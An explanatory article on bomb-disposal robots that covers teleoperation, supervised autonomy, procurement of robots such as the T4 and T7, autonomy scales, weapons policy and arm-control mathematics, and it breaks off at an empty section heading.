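# Supervised autonomy in bomb-disposal robots: from remote control to mission-level commands

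## What bomb-disposal robots do and how they are controlled

A bomb-disposal robot is a remote-controlled vehicle, usually on tracks, that carries cameras, an arm and tools to a suspected explosive device so that a person does not have to stand beside it. Armies and police forces use these robots for explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), which means finding, identifying, making safe and removing explosive devices and munitions. Some of these are factory-made, such as shells and grenades, and specialists can look up their designs. An improvised explosive device (IED) is a home-made bomb whose design the disposal team does not know in advance.

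Since the first bomb-disposal robot appeared in 1972, a trained operator has commanded almost every movement. Under supervised autonomy, the robot chooses and carries out some actions, such as the path to a doorway or the angle of a grasp, while the operator directs it and can intervene. In the most autonomous form, the operator gives a mission-level command, which states the desired result ("inspect this room") and leaves the steps to the robot. Supervised autonomy could make the work faster and reduce the operator's load, but a badly chosen movement beside a bomb cannot be undone.

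### One call-out, from arrival to clearance

Forces News' *Exercise Saton Force* puts the workload of the British Army's 11 EOD Regiment at 2,500 to 3,000 tasks a year on the UK mainland. A squadron commander said that typically 500 of these may be IEDs. In Forces News' *Inside rigorous training and testing army bomb squads*, a sergeant describes going to North Wales for a Second World War shell one day and to a built-up area for an IED another. The robot therefore has to work in places the team seldom gets to choose, including fields, stairwells, cars and station platforms.

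A call-out begins with a survey from a distance. Police move the public back and hold a cordon, while the team questions witnesses, studies the site and picks a control point and a route for the robot. This can take many police officers. The yearly exercise that Forces News covered tested 15 disposal specialists and involved more than 700 police. The site can also be hard to reach. In Forces News' *£140k Dragon Runner robot and Puma helicopters*, a team in Cyprus on permanent 30-minute readiness rehearses a call to a suspicious device high in the Troodos mountains, which requires helicopters as well as a small robot.

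In the next stage, the approach, the operator drives the robot to the object, which may mean climbing stairs, opening doors or working along the aisle of a bus. During the inspection that follows, the robot's cameras show the object from several sides, and some robots also carry an X-ray set or an explosives detector. The operator has to identify the object, which is quite often somebody's luggage.

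If the object is not luggage, the team makes it safe. The robot may carry a disruptor, which fires to break up a device before it can go off, or place an explosive charge that destroys a munition where it lies. The robot then goes back to check what remains and to search for anything the first inspection missed. Once the team is satisfied, it hands the site back to the police.

Distance is the main protection in bomb disposal. Fragments spread out as they fly, so doubling a person's distance cuts the number heading towards them to about a quarter, and air resistance slows the ones that arrive. The pressure wave also weakens steeply as it spreads. Another hundred metres protects a person more than anything they can wear. During the conflict in Northern Ireland, 23 disposal specialists died, according to the MP Jim Shannon, cited in UA.News' *British Army acquires robots for bomb disposal*.

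Sometimes the robot cannot finish the task because a gap is too narrow, the arm cannot reach, a door will not open, or the radio link fails. The team may send a second robot, if it has one. Otherwise a specialist puts on a heavy padded suit and helmet and walks up to the device, an approach British teams call "the long walk". The suit stops many fragments and softens some of the blast, but it also slows the wearer and narrows their view, and no suit reliably saves a person at arm's length from a large charge. Any evaluation of a new control method should therefore include how often a person still has to approach the device.

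### The robot and its control station

The US military's Man Transportable Robotic System programme bought two commercial robots for disposal teams. Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced* describes the system as a vehicle with an arm, imaging sensors and a control station, light enough for two people to carry. Nearly all disposal robots follow the same plan, but they differ greatly in size. The programme's PackBot weighed 24 kg and its TALON 45 kg. The British Army now uses two models made by the American company L3Harris, the T4, which weighs just over 100 kg, and the T7, which weighs about 300 kg. Heavier robots can lift more and withstand the recoil of bigger tools, but lighter ones can fit down the aisle of an aeroplane.

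The robot turns on the spot by running one track forwards and the other back, and hinged "flippers" help some models climb stairs. Several cameras point forwards, backwards and along the arm. Their pictures go to the control station, and the operator's commands come back, by radio or through a cable that unwinds behind the robot. A cable carries a steady signal but limits the range and catches on furniture. Radio leaves the robot free to go round corners, though walls weaken the signal. A voice link that TALON's maker announced in 2009 had a stated range of 800 metres with a clear line of sight.

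Controlling the arm takes most of the skill. Its joints are arranged much like a human arm's, with a swivelling base, a shoulder, an elbow and one or more wrist joints, and it ends in a gripper that opens and closes. On the simplest control stations, each joint has its own switch or lever, so the operator has to move more than one joint just to move the gripper slightly forwards.

A simplified arm, seen from the side, has two rigid links, each half a metre long. If the upper link makes an angle *a* with the ground and the forearm makes an angle *b*, the gripper is 0.5 cos *a* + 0.5 cos *b* metres forward of the shoulder and 0.5 sin *a* + 0.5 sin *b* metres above it. Suppose the upper link starts at 60° and the forearm is level. When the operator lowers the shoulder by 10° to reach forwards, the attached forearm also tilts down by 10°, so the gripper moves about 6 cm forwards but drops nearly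 14 cm. Raising the elbow by about 16° restores the height and leaves the gripper 7 cm further forward than at the start, but it now points about 6° upwards, so the operator must also correct the wrist. Even in a plane with no obstacles, this short reach takes three commands.

Flat video makes remote control harder because a single camera records the direction of each point in the scene but not its distance. A small handle close by and a large one further away can look the same size on screen. Operators judge distance by using a second camera at the side, watching shadows, or moving the gripper slowly forwards until it touches something, although contact is best avoided near a bomb.

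In newer control stations, the operator moves a handgrip and software calculates the joint angles that make the gripper follow. The handgrip also gives haptic (physical) feedback, which lets operators "feel" their way through a task with the T7, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *British Army receives pioneering bomb disposal robots*. This improves the controls but does not make the robot autonomous, because the operator still decides where the gripper goes at every moment.

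### From the Wheelbarrow to the T7

Lieutenant-Colonel Peter Miller, a retired British tank officer, built the first Wheelbarrow robot in 1972 for Army teams in Northern Ireland, naming it after the electrically powered wheelbarrow whose chassis he used. The robot carried a disruptor up to the device while the operator stayed at a distance. The Army lost more than 400 Wheelbarrows on operations over the following decades.

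Bomb-disposal robots were a specialist's tool until the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when militaries began using them in large numbers. According to Defense Industry Daily, in 2005 some American soldiers were using children's toys to look for roadside bombs. The number of military robots of all types in the two countries rose from about 150 in 2004 to nearly 5,000 by April 2007. PackBot, from the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Foster-Miller's TALON made up much of the disposal fleet. They inspected suspicious objects, placed charges, and took the damage when a device went off.

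In a 2007 announcement about selling more robots and spare parts, the manufacturer Foster-Miller said that repair shops in Iraq were fixing more than 400 bomb-damaged robots a week, most of them within four hours, and that troops carried out over 30,000 counter-IED missions a year in the two countries. That repair rate seems high for the number of missions, since 400 repairs a week is about 20,000 a year, or two for every three missions. Perhaps the company counted a good deal of ordinary wear as bomb damage. Explosions certainly damaged many robots, but the rate is uncertain.

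Britain replaced the Wheelbarrow with the T7. In December 2018, the UK Ministry of Defence announced the delivery of the first four of 56 robots, ordered for £55 million. The deliveries followed eight weeks of acceptance trials that covered rough ground, lifting, dexterity, climate, vibration and live firing. Defence Today's *British Army to acquire L3Harris T4 EOD robots* (2024) counts 122 T7s under the same project, so the size of the fleet is unclear. Later orders might account for the difference, but the ministry's announcement supports only 56.

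### Four ways to open a door

Even with better cameras, stronger arms and haptic grips, the operator still chose the robot's movements. Comparing different commands for the same task helps show what changes when the robot makes some of those choices.

| Control | Meaning | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The operator commands every movement. | The operator drives up to the door, steers the gripper onto the handle, closes it, turns it and reverses the robot to pull. |
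| Supervised autonomy | The robot chooses and carries out some actions while a person directs it and can intervene. | The operator marks the handle on the video. The robot works out the reach and the grasp, then waits while the operator commands the turn and the pull. |
| Supervisor mode | The operator gives a task or goal and the robot chooses the steps. | The operator orders "open that door". The robot finds the handle, picks a grasp, turns, pulls and backs clear, and the operator watches, ready to stop it. |
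| Full autonomy | The robot chooses its tasks as well as its steps, and no person directs it. | The robot meets a closed door during a search, opens it and goes through, with nobody ordering or watching. |

Supervisor mode is one setting within supervised autonomy, and its name is a descriptive label that no standard defines. A robot can move between rows during a single call-out. In a click-to-drive system, for example, the operator picks a destination on the screen and the robot drives itself there. The same operator may then guide the arm by hand and fire the disruptor by direct command.

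In *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, a white paper on military robotics, Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) define autonomy as "the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input", though they note that this working definition is not universally accepted. It covers both a robot that can close its gripper on a handle the operator has marked and one that can search a house alone. A buyer would therefore want to know which tasks an "autonomous" robot can do without human input.

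### What is in service in 2025 and 2026

Arkin and Sukhatme wrote in 2015 that disposal robots mostly did reconnaissance and delivered explosive charges, and that a technician usually teleoperated them for both. They saw great scope for more autonomy, which could shorten each job and perhaps let one technician run several vehicles. More than ten years later, armies' purchase announcements still describe teleoperation.

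The clearest case is the T4, the smaller companion to the T7. The UK Ministry of Defence announced a £21 million contract for 50 of them in *New bomb disposal robots for the British Army* (2024). It said operators would be able to use the robots to drive along narrow aisles, climb stairs, unzip bags and open glove boxes from a safe distance, with haptic feedback. The announcement lists no task that the robot would do by itself. The ministry's procurement arm, DE&S, later reported the first deliveries in *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces* and put the project at £32 million, which may cover more than the original contract. The robots go to Army and Royal Navy teams in the UK, Cyprus and Gibraltar. An Army colonel said the T4 would close a gap in the British response by getting into confined spaces. That should mean operators have to walk up to a device less often.

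According to the 2024 announcement, the first T4s were due before the end of that year. ADS's *DE&S delivers first batch of L3Harris T4 robots to UK forces* (2025), a notice on the trade body's site, is dated 18 September 2025, yet an official quoted in the DE&S account said delivery milestones were met ahead of schedule. These accounts are consistent only if the first robots arrived well before their delivery was announced or if someone had reset the schedule.

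According to UA.News, which credits UK Defence Journal, a British defence minister told the House of Commons that the Army had acquired new medium-class disposal robots. The report gives no model, number or price. UK Defence Journal's *UK forces receive first batch of L3Harris T4 bomb robots* had already covered the T4, officially described as a medium uncrewed ground vehicle. Judging by the size class, the minister was most likely describing the existing T4 order, and the UA.News report gives no evidence of a second fleet.

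Other countries are buying the same robots. *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions* (Fletcher, 2026) reported a deal for 34 T7s in January 2026. L3Harris' product page, *Robotic Systems*, lists Belgium's selection of the T4 in June 2025 and a delivery to Australia's forces in May 2026. The company also claims there that its haptic controller makes operating the T7 feel as natural as moving one's own hand, and that the T4 is the most capable robot of its size, but it provides no comparative test alongside these claims. Notably, L3Harris markets both robots on their strength, their reach and how the controls feel, although it has every reason to advertise autonomy.

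### What teams have only demonstrated

Besides the robots in service, there are prototypes, trial systems and new products. L3Harris (2025) describes a T7 with two arms, one strong and one dexterous, which it showed to British operators at a Ministry of Defence training site. A second arm could hold a backpack still while the first unzips it, a job that many one-armed robots cannot do. It also gives the operator twice as many joints to manage, still through a haptic controller.

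One form of autonomy now reaching the market is map-making. Wylie (2026), in *Backpackable Ground Robot Launched for Explosive Ordnance Disposal*, reports the June 2026 launch of AeroVironment's TOM 50 RE, a robot weighing under 10 kg that maps a building's interior as it moves, without satellite positioning. The technique, simultaneous localisation and mapping, compares successive sensor readings to estimate both the shape of the surroundings and the robot's place in them. The operator can then mark points of interest on the map. Mapping relieves the operator of keeping track of where everything is, but it does not automate the arm or the disruptor. The report is based on the maker's description of a new product at a trade show, not on a record of service.

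The fullest public account of autonomy in British bomb disposal covers a four-day trial that the UK Ministry of Defence's research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), ran with L3Harris, Marlborough Communications and AeroVironment. The ministry announced the trial on 5 February 2025. According to its *New robots lead the way in bomb disposal innovation*, robots used sensors to classify and identify threats, opened and closed doors, climbed stairs, inspected IEDs and fired disruptors at them, in one case from a robot dog. Drones looked for threats and for people inside the safety cordon.

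The announcement uses the word "autonomous" for opening and closing doors and for the drones' detection of threats and people, but not for the stair-climbing, the inspection or the firing. It does not explain what autonomous door-opening involves. The term could describe a robot that grasps a handle the operator has marked or one that obeys the command "open that door". Dstl has also tested drones that recognise munitions on the ground, in a separate trial described in the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel*.

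Army Recognition's *UK advances ground robotic trials for threat detection and bomb disposal* goes further than the ministry's announcement. It identifies the robot dog as Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot and says the dog and disruptor together can approach, assess and neutralise threats "without direct human intervention". That phrase could mean only that no human stands at the device, which has been true of every disposal robot since the Wheelbarrow. Nothing in the ministry's announcement supports the stronger reading, that the dog assessed a bomb and decided to fire.

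The ministry reported that the robots had successfully detected and defused bomb threats, that the technology could lighten the operator's burden and let delicate movements be "completed reliably", and that operators had praised it. It published no number of attempts, success rates or times. Without these figures, readers cannot tell how often an operator had to take over at a door, whether the autonomous method beat a good operator with a handgrip, or whether the new methods reduce the number of long walks. Ten months later, an MP asked how many more such trials had taken place. In a written answer, *Bomb Disposal*, the responsible minister replied only that Dstl had run three more with land robots (Pollard, 2025).

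## Deciding which actions the robot may choose

A team might let the robot pick its own path across a car park but still want a specialist to command every movement once the gripper reaches a suspicious bag. A single autonomy rating for the whole robot doesn't show this difference. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (Schneider and Wildermuth, 2019) places rescue robots, most of which come from bomb disposal, on one spectrum from teleoperation to full autonomy. A "semi-autonomous" robot, between the two extremes, handles some functions, often low-level ones such as steering, while the operator keeps high-level control.

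That label would fit both a robot that drives itself to the bag but leaves the lifting to the operator, and one that the operator drives to the bag but that lifts it on its own. Disposal teams would treat these robots differently, so it makes more sense to set autonomy separately for each action.

### Three scales of autonomy

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published the best-known scale in 1978 as part of their work on undersea robots, whose operators also work far from the robot. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer can share a decision. The table follows the wording that later became usual.

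| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything without the computer's help. |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options. |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few. |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves. |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto its choice, then acts. |
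| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person. |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request. |
| 9 | The computer acts and determines whether to inform the person. |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without involving the person. |

The scale describes who makes the final decision, but not how serious a wrong decision would be. Level 7 would be fine for turning a camera, but if the robot fired a disruptor at that level, the operator would learn of the shot only afterwards. The scale also works best for decisions that come one at a time. Opening a door takes several, and a team might want level 6 for the grasp and level 1 for the pull.

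In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed part of this problem by dividing automation into four functions, which are gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Each function can be automated to a different level. For example, a robot that maps a building as it moves automates much of the gathering and analysis but leaves the decisions to the operator. The three researchers also advised designers to consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

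Their division suits a control room, where reading a radar screen does not move the aircraft. In bomb disposal, gathering information can disturb the device. An operator who drags the gripper across the ground to look for wires may pull on one. This is one of the riskiest movements in the job, and a designer who automated information gathering because it seemed harmless would automate this movement too.

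Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, proposes four levels specifically for supervised autonomy. At level 1, a person sets a goal state and the robot adjusts itself to reach it, without adapting to changes in its surroundings. At level 2, the robot works under continuous, intensive supervision on entry-level tasks, which have simple rules and results it can measure itself. At level 3, it also performs specialist tasks, still under continuous supervision. A level 4 robot is as reliable as a human expert and consults one only when it estimates that it needs to.

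Li's example of an entry-level task is grasping an object, since the robot can check whether it is holding the object. That check is enough for a branch lying in the robot's path. With a suspicious bag, sensors can confirm a firm grip but not whether the robot should have picked the bag up. Level 4 has a related weakness, because the robot must recognise an unusual situation before it can call for help, and a bomb-maker may have deliberately made the situation look ordinary.

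### Three tests for each action

What the scales mostly leave out is the physical result of a wrong movement. No standard prescribes the following tests, but a team could apply them to any action before settling who chooses it:

- Reversibility: can the team undo a mistake?
- Visibility: can the operator see the mistake in time to stop it?
- Force: does the action put force or energy into the device?

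Force should be the most important factor in deciding which actions the robot may choose. If an action pushes, pulls, tilts or fires at the device, a specialist should decide whether and when it happens, even if software helps with the movement. Visibility is easier to improve. If a delayed picture and a stop command take a second between them, a gripper moving at 10 cm a second travels 10 cm in that time, but only 1 cm if it moves at 1 cm a second. Slowing down can give the operator time to intervene, but it does not make it safe to pull a wire.

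The table shows how the tests apply to six common actions when the team knows roughly where the device is and has no particular reason to suspect the door.

| Action | Can the team undo a mistake? | Can the operator see it in time? | Force or energy into the device? | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to a target | Usually, by reversing, but not after a fall downstairs | Usually, at low speed with a clear view | No, if the robot stops well short | The operator sets the stopping point and the robot picks the path. |
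| Opening a door | Partly: the robot can close it again, but not undo what the movement set off | Often not, since the door hides the far side | No, if nothing connects the door to the device | The operator decides whether to open it. The robot can work the handle. |
| Dragging the gripper to look for wires | No | Seldom, because thin wires show up badly on video | Yes, if it catches one | The operator commands the movement. |
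| Placing an X-ray panel | Yes, unless the panel knocks the device | Usually, with a second camera at the side | Only if the panel touches it | The robot can carry the panel close. The operator places it. |
| Lifting an object | No: putting it down does not undo the lift | Often too late | Yes | The operator decides and commands the lift. The robot can keep the gripper level. |
| Firing a disruptor | No | No | Yes, on purpose | The operator alone gives the firing command. The robot can hold still. |

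Most rows divide the action between the operator and the robot. For example, the robot can carry the X-ray panel across a room by itself, because dropping it on the way would only waste a few minutes. The operator takes over before the last few centimetres, where the rigid panel could bump the suspected bomb.

### Rigged doors and other hard cases

If someone may have attached a device to the door, the door is in effect part of the device, so pulling the door fails all three tests.

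The command "open that door" involves two decisions, whether to open the door and how to do it. The robot's sensors help mainly with how. Whether to open it depends on things the cameras may never show, such as who last walked through and what a witness saw, so the specialist should make that decision. The specialist can then let the robot work out how to operate the handle.

In an office building with thirty doors, approving each door separately could use up much of the time that autonomy was meant to save. The team could instead approve doors in groups, such as all those staff had used since the suspect left, and a specialist would still be making a reasoned judgement. A broad order such as "inspect this floor" is riskier because the robot's planning software could choose the doors, unless the order also limits which ones it may open.

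The robot should also stop when a door resists more than expected. An operator with haptic feedback might feel a snag, whereas software that pulled harder until the door moved would ignore that warning. A force limit is easy to program, but a stiff hinge and a snagged wire can produce similar readings, so a cautious robot will return control to the operator for many doors that are only badly hung.

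Driving can also put force on a device if the team is wrong about where the device is, and there may be a second one hidden under the carpet. Self-driving makes most sense on ground the robot has already crossed, such as on the trip back to fetch another tool, though a safe first crossing doesn't guarantee a safe second one.

Stopping is not always safe. A robot that stops while driving usually just stays where it is, but one that stops halfway through a lift leaves a suspicious object hanging from its gripper. The operator must then choose between continuing the lift and putting the object down. The decision to lift should therefore include a plan for what to do if the lift goes wrong.

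Software that labels objects on the video can put people in danger, even though it seems to pass the tests because it touches nothing and the operator can correct its labels. If it labels a bomb as harmless luggage, the operator may send someone up to it. The four functions of Parasuraman and his colleagues are more useful here than the tests, because they include analysis as a separate function that can fail by itself. A sensible limit would be to let the software flag suspicious objects but never declare one safe.

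### How much to leave to the specialist

The case for leaving judgements to the specialist is strongest for judgements about the device itself. Li calls human experts' opinions "the gold standard" and says that deep learning often needs more training data than robotics can supply. Deep learning also performs poorly when new cases differ from the training examples. Vision software has improved a great deal since 2019, but an IED-maker can deliberately build a device unlike those examples.

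This argument is much weaker for opening doors, climbing stairs and driving down corridors. Developers can test a robot on thousands of door handles, and years of bomb-disposal training do not make a technician especially good at steering a robot down a hallway. Requiring the technician to control every movement uses their limited attention on work that needs little expertise.

Saving time is one reason to delegate more to the robot. An Army Technology article from about 2013 argued that faster disposal would reduce the threat to nearby soldiers and the exposure of the robot's operator, especially in forward positions. On a British street, the operator is usually behind a cordon, so the gain is partly in convenience. The UK Ministry of Defence hopes that drones watching the cordon will speed up operations and reduce disruption to the public. Speed matters everywhere, though, if the device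 has a timer. The counterargument is that a mistake is worse than a delay, and that it is more sensible to save time on the approach and return trips.

Fatigue is another reason to hand over the driving. Schneider and Wildermuth write that in teleoperation the operator has to interpret the video continuously while controlling the motors, steering round obstacles and finding the way. An operator who has just spent twenty minutes steering the robot on a staircase may have less concentration left for the device. That seems plausible, but neither their review nor the Army Technology article measures fatigue in disposal teams. Supervision can also be tiring or dull, so handing over the driving might replace one kind of strain with another.

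The Army Technology article relies heavily on Jorgen Pedersen, then head of RE2, an American company developing two-armed robots for the US Army. He expected operators to begin with small commands such as "align gripper with door knob" and only eventually to order "open the door". He also predicted supervised autonomy for two-armed robots within a decade. That was too optimistic for robots in service, but the progression he expected fits the tests well, since small commands let the operator check each stage.

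Delegation might also let one person run several robots. If each robot needs one minute of attention and then works alone for four, one operator could in principle keep five busy, because (1 + 4) ÷ 1 = 5, provided that no two need help at the same moment. If a robot needs constant attention, the operator can run only one. The benefit would therefore come mostly in searching a large building or a long road. Beside a device, the operator should be watching a single gripper, and extra robots could become a distraction.

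### Roger, a robot with human-controlled hands

With Roger, a new humanoid robot from the American start-up Minerva Humanoids, a specialist controls the arms while software handles walking, balance and getting up after a fall. According to 24 Kanal's *Замість сапера до вибухівки піде гуманоїд Roger*, the specialist wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through cameras in the robot's head and controls its arms by moving their own. In one scenario the company describes, Roger walks up to a suspicious drone, sets up X-ray equipment, scans it and, after the check, carries it to a protective container.

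The chief executive's biography on the website of RAISE Summit, a technology conference, describes Minerva's robots as "teleoperated", which is accurate for the hands but not for the legs.

Minerva's division of control is sensible by the force test, because a specialist controls the hands, which touch the device. Walking is also well suited to software, since nobody could balance a two-legged robot by remote control for long. But the operator cannot easily take over the walking if the software fails. A humanoid that loses power may fall on the device, whereas a tracked robot generally stays upright.

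The legs and hands also affect each other. If a 90 kg robot holds a 10 kg object 60 cm in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by (10 × 0.6) ÷ 100 metres, or 6 cm, which is a good part of the length of a foot. The balance software must make the robot lean back or take a step, and the object moves too unless the arms compensate. The software then partly determines how the suspicious object moves, even though the specialist controls the hands.

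Roger is still at an early stage. Minerva, founded in late 2025, says it went from a concept to a walking robot in five months, and it planned its first paid pilot projects for autumn 2026. It has demonstrated Roger at NATO's bomb-disposal centre in Slovakia, but 24 Kanal notes that this was not a purchase. Minerva says Roger weighs under 100 kg, but as of October 2026 it had not published the robot's battery life, speed, maximum load or hand precision. Without a figure for hand precision, a buyer cannot tell whether Roger's hands would do better than a tracked robot's gripper.

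### Whether weapons policy covers a disruptor

Because a disruptor fires at something, a robot carrying one might legally count as a weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, does not mention disruptors or disposal robots. It applies only to the department's organisations, so it does not cover civilian police bomb squads.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, unexploded ordnance and systems that "are not weapon systems". The exclusion for unexploded ordnance covers the munition, not the robot that shoots at it. The exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems, which was added in 2023 and is not in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), is more likely to cover the robot. If a disruptor is viewed as a tool for making a device safe, the directive does not apply. However, the directive leaves the definition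 of "weapon system" to a separate military dictionary, so its text alone does not establish that the robot is excluded.

If a disruptor does count as a weapon, remote control alone would not exempt the robot from the directive, whose stated purpose includes remotely operated armed platforms. Human Rights Watch (2023) likewise gives remotely operated armed drones as an example of the semi-autonomous systems the directive covers. Whether the robot needs the directive's special senior review depends on who selects the target. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this review, and a robot that fires at a device its operator has chosen would fit that category.

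A robot that identified a bomb and fired without further input would be an autonomous weapon system under the directive. So would one that gave the operator time to veto the shot, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the definition includes weapons that an operator can override. Three senior officials would have to approve such a system before formal development, and three would have to approve it again before it entered service. The directive exempts defence against certain attacks, but a planted bomb is not obviously an incoming attack. It also exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, but a disruptor uses kinetic force.

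Even then, the directive would not forbid the robot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, points out that the earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 text keeps the looser requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Laboratory work and field experiments do not need the senior review, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023), and the deputy secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent.

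These rules may soon change. A presidential memo of June 2026 orders an update of the directive, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). The memo gives the Pentagon 90 days, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, so the deadline would have passed in early September. There was no sign of a new version in the news by early October, but the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April without telling the public.

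*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, uses different wording. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It is doubtful whether breaking up a bomb counts as attacking a target in this sense. Even if it does, the robot satisfies the policy when the operator selects the device and gives the firing command. A robot that selected the device and fired by itself would be much harder to justify.

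### Who answers for a mistake

Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the weapon's safety rules. Commanders must also use the weapon in line with its design, testing and operator training. These duties apply to a disposal robot only if it counts as a weapon system, but a team could still use them as a guide to dividing responsibility if it doesn't.

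Suppose an operator orders a robot to open a door and an explosion follows. If the operator ignored a witness who had warned about the door, the error lies in the decision to open it. If the robot pulled harder than its stated limit, investigators should look at the manufacturer and at whoever accepted the robot into service. A commander who sent it into conditions outside its tests would also share responsibility. Who would pay compensation or face discipline depends on national law and the facts.

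Li expects courts to turn to panels of human experts in disputes over a robot's conduct in a complex task, and argues that supervised autonomy helps because experts make the critical decisions. Supervised autonomy helps in this way only if the expert had a real chance to decide. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. An operator who had half a second to veto a movement could easily be blamed in this way.

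The directive requires controls to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, which is useful even for robots the directive may not cover. A disposal team could add a time-stamped log of every command, robot choice and stop. Investigators could then check whether the person they hold responsible for a movement was the one who chose it.

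## Commanding a movement or a grasp

Moving the arm one joint at a time is slow, and working out how the joints should turn is the easiest task to hand over to a computer. In "fly the gripper" control, the operator pushes a joystick in the direction the gripper should go, and the computer calculates how fast each joint has to turn. This is still teleoperation, but the same calculation lets an arm reach by itself for an object the operator has clicked on.

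### Flying the gripper

The calculation uses the Jacobian matrix, a table that converts joint speeds into gripper velocity. For example, an arm seen from the side might have a 0.5 m upper link and a 0.4 m forearm. The upper link is at an angle *a* above the ground, and the elbow is bent by an angle *e*, which is zero when the arm is straight. The gripper is 0.5 cos *a* + 0.4 cos(*a* + *e*) metres forward of the shoulder and 0.5 sin *a* + 0.4 sin(*a* + *e*) metres above it. Differentiating each expression with respect to *a* and *e* gives the four entries of the matrix, in metres of gripper movement per radian (about 57°) of joint movement.

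| Gripper movement | From turning the shoulder | From turning the elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | −0.5 sin *a* − 0.4 sin(*a* + *e*) | −0.4 sin(*a* + *e*) |
| Upward | 0.5 cos *a* + 0.4 cos(*a* + *e*) | 0.4 cos(*a* + *e*) |

Multiplying this matrix by the joint speeds gives the gripper's velocity. The joystick supplies the velocity, so the computer multiplies it by the inverse of the matrix to get the joint speeds. Calculating the inverse means dividing by the determinant, which for this arm is 0.5 × 0.4 × sin *e*. The determinant is 0.20 when the elbow is bent at 90° and 0.017 at 5°. At 0° the determinant is zero and the matrix has no inverse, a condition called a singularity.

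Suppose the operator wants the gripper to come straight back towards the shoulder at 10 cm a second. The required elbow speed is the distance from shoulder to gripper times the gripper's speed, divided by the determinant. With the elbow bent 90°, this is 0.64 × 0.1 ÷ 0.20, or 0.32 radians (18°) a second. At 5° it is 0.90 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0174, or almost 300° a second. The required speed falls quickly, to about 80° a second after 1 cm of travel, when the elbow has bent to about 18°. It also depends on direction, and swinging the same outstretched arm up or down at 10 cm a second takes only 6° a second at the shoulder. Still, an operator reaching deep into a car will often have the arm nearly straight and want to pull it straight back out.

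A disposal robot's elbow is unlikely to turn at 300° a second. If the elbow lags while the shoulder keeps to its calculated speed, the gripper veers off its line. Software can slow all the joints in proportion, which keeps the gripper moving in the right direction, but very slowly. *Translational control of a graphically simulated robot arm by kinematic rate equations*, a NASA study, developed different equations that let an operator keep moving the hand of a simulated arm at or near full stretch. Wrists have a similar problem when two of their axes line up. Another NASA simulation study, *Kinematic rate control of simulated robot hand at or near wrist singularity*, found that joints reached their speed limits well away from this alignment, even when the operator commanded slow rotation.

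Engineers at the Utah company Autonomous Solutions put this kind of control on a PackBot with US Navy funding. Johnston, Alberts and colleagues describe the work in *Manipulator Autonomy for EOD Robots*, whose latest reference dates from 2008. They used three of the arm's five joints to position the gripper and calculated the joint speeds with a pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also works when the inverse does not exist. If no joint speeds can produce the requested velocity, the pseudoinverse gives speeds that produce the closest achievable one, and if many can, it gives the smallest. When the arm is exactly straight, it leaves out the impossible inward movement. But when the elbow is bent by even a degree, this arm's pseudoinverse is the same as its inverse and gives the same extreme speeds, so the controller still needs speed limits.

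L3Harris already sells cruder aids for the T4. Its *T4 Payloads and Accessories* (2026) lists stored arm positions and a "motion rewind" function. Rewinding presumably reverses the arm's recent joint movements, so an operator could back it out of a car window without planning a path. But the path may no longer be clear if the car door has moved or the gripper is now holding something.

### How a click becomes a point in space

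A robot driven by joystick needs no information about its surroundings because the operator is watching them. If the operator instead clicks on a bag to send the arm there, the robot needs the distance to the bag, which a flat picture does not show.

Each point in a camera image corresponds to a line running out from the camera, and the object the operator clicked on could be anywhere along it. To find the distance, Johnston and colleagues used a world model, the robot's stored estimate of the shapes, objects and positions around it. Their software combined stereo camera and laser scanner readings into a single 3D model, then chose the first point where the line met a surface. The operator could not have meant to click on anything farther along the line, because that surface would hide it from the camera.

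For example, if a camera is 1 m above an empty floor and its line of sight slopes down at 20°, the line meets the floor 2.75 m ahead. If a box 40 cm high stands 2 m ahead, the line is 27 cm above the floor when it reaches the box, so it meets the front of the box and the robot takes that point as the target. To mark a whole object instead of a point on its surface, the operator selects it in two or more views, and the software finds the volume where the selections overlap.

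The method is still in use. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes an operator interface in which a virtual footprint snaps to the scanned ground under the mouse, and a click places the robot's next step there. That robot was not built for bomb disposal, and misplacing a foot carries different risks from misplacing a gripper, but placing either correctly depends on an accurate model of the surface.

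### Click and go, click and grasp, drag for wire

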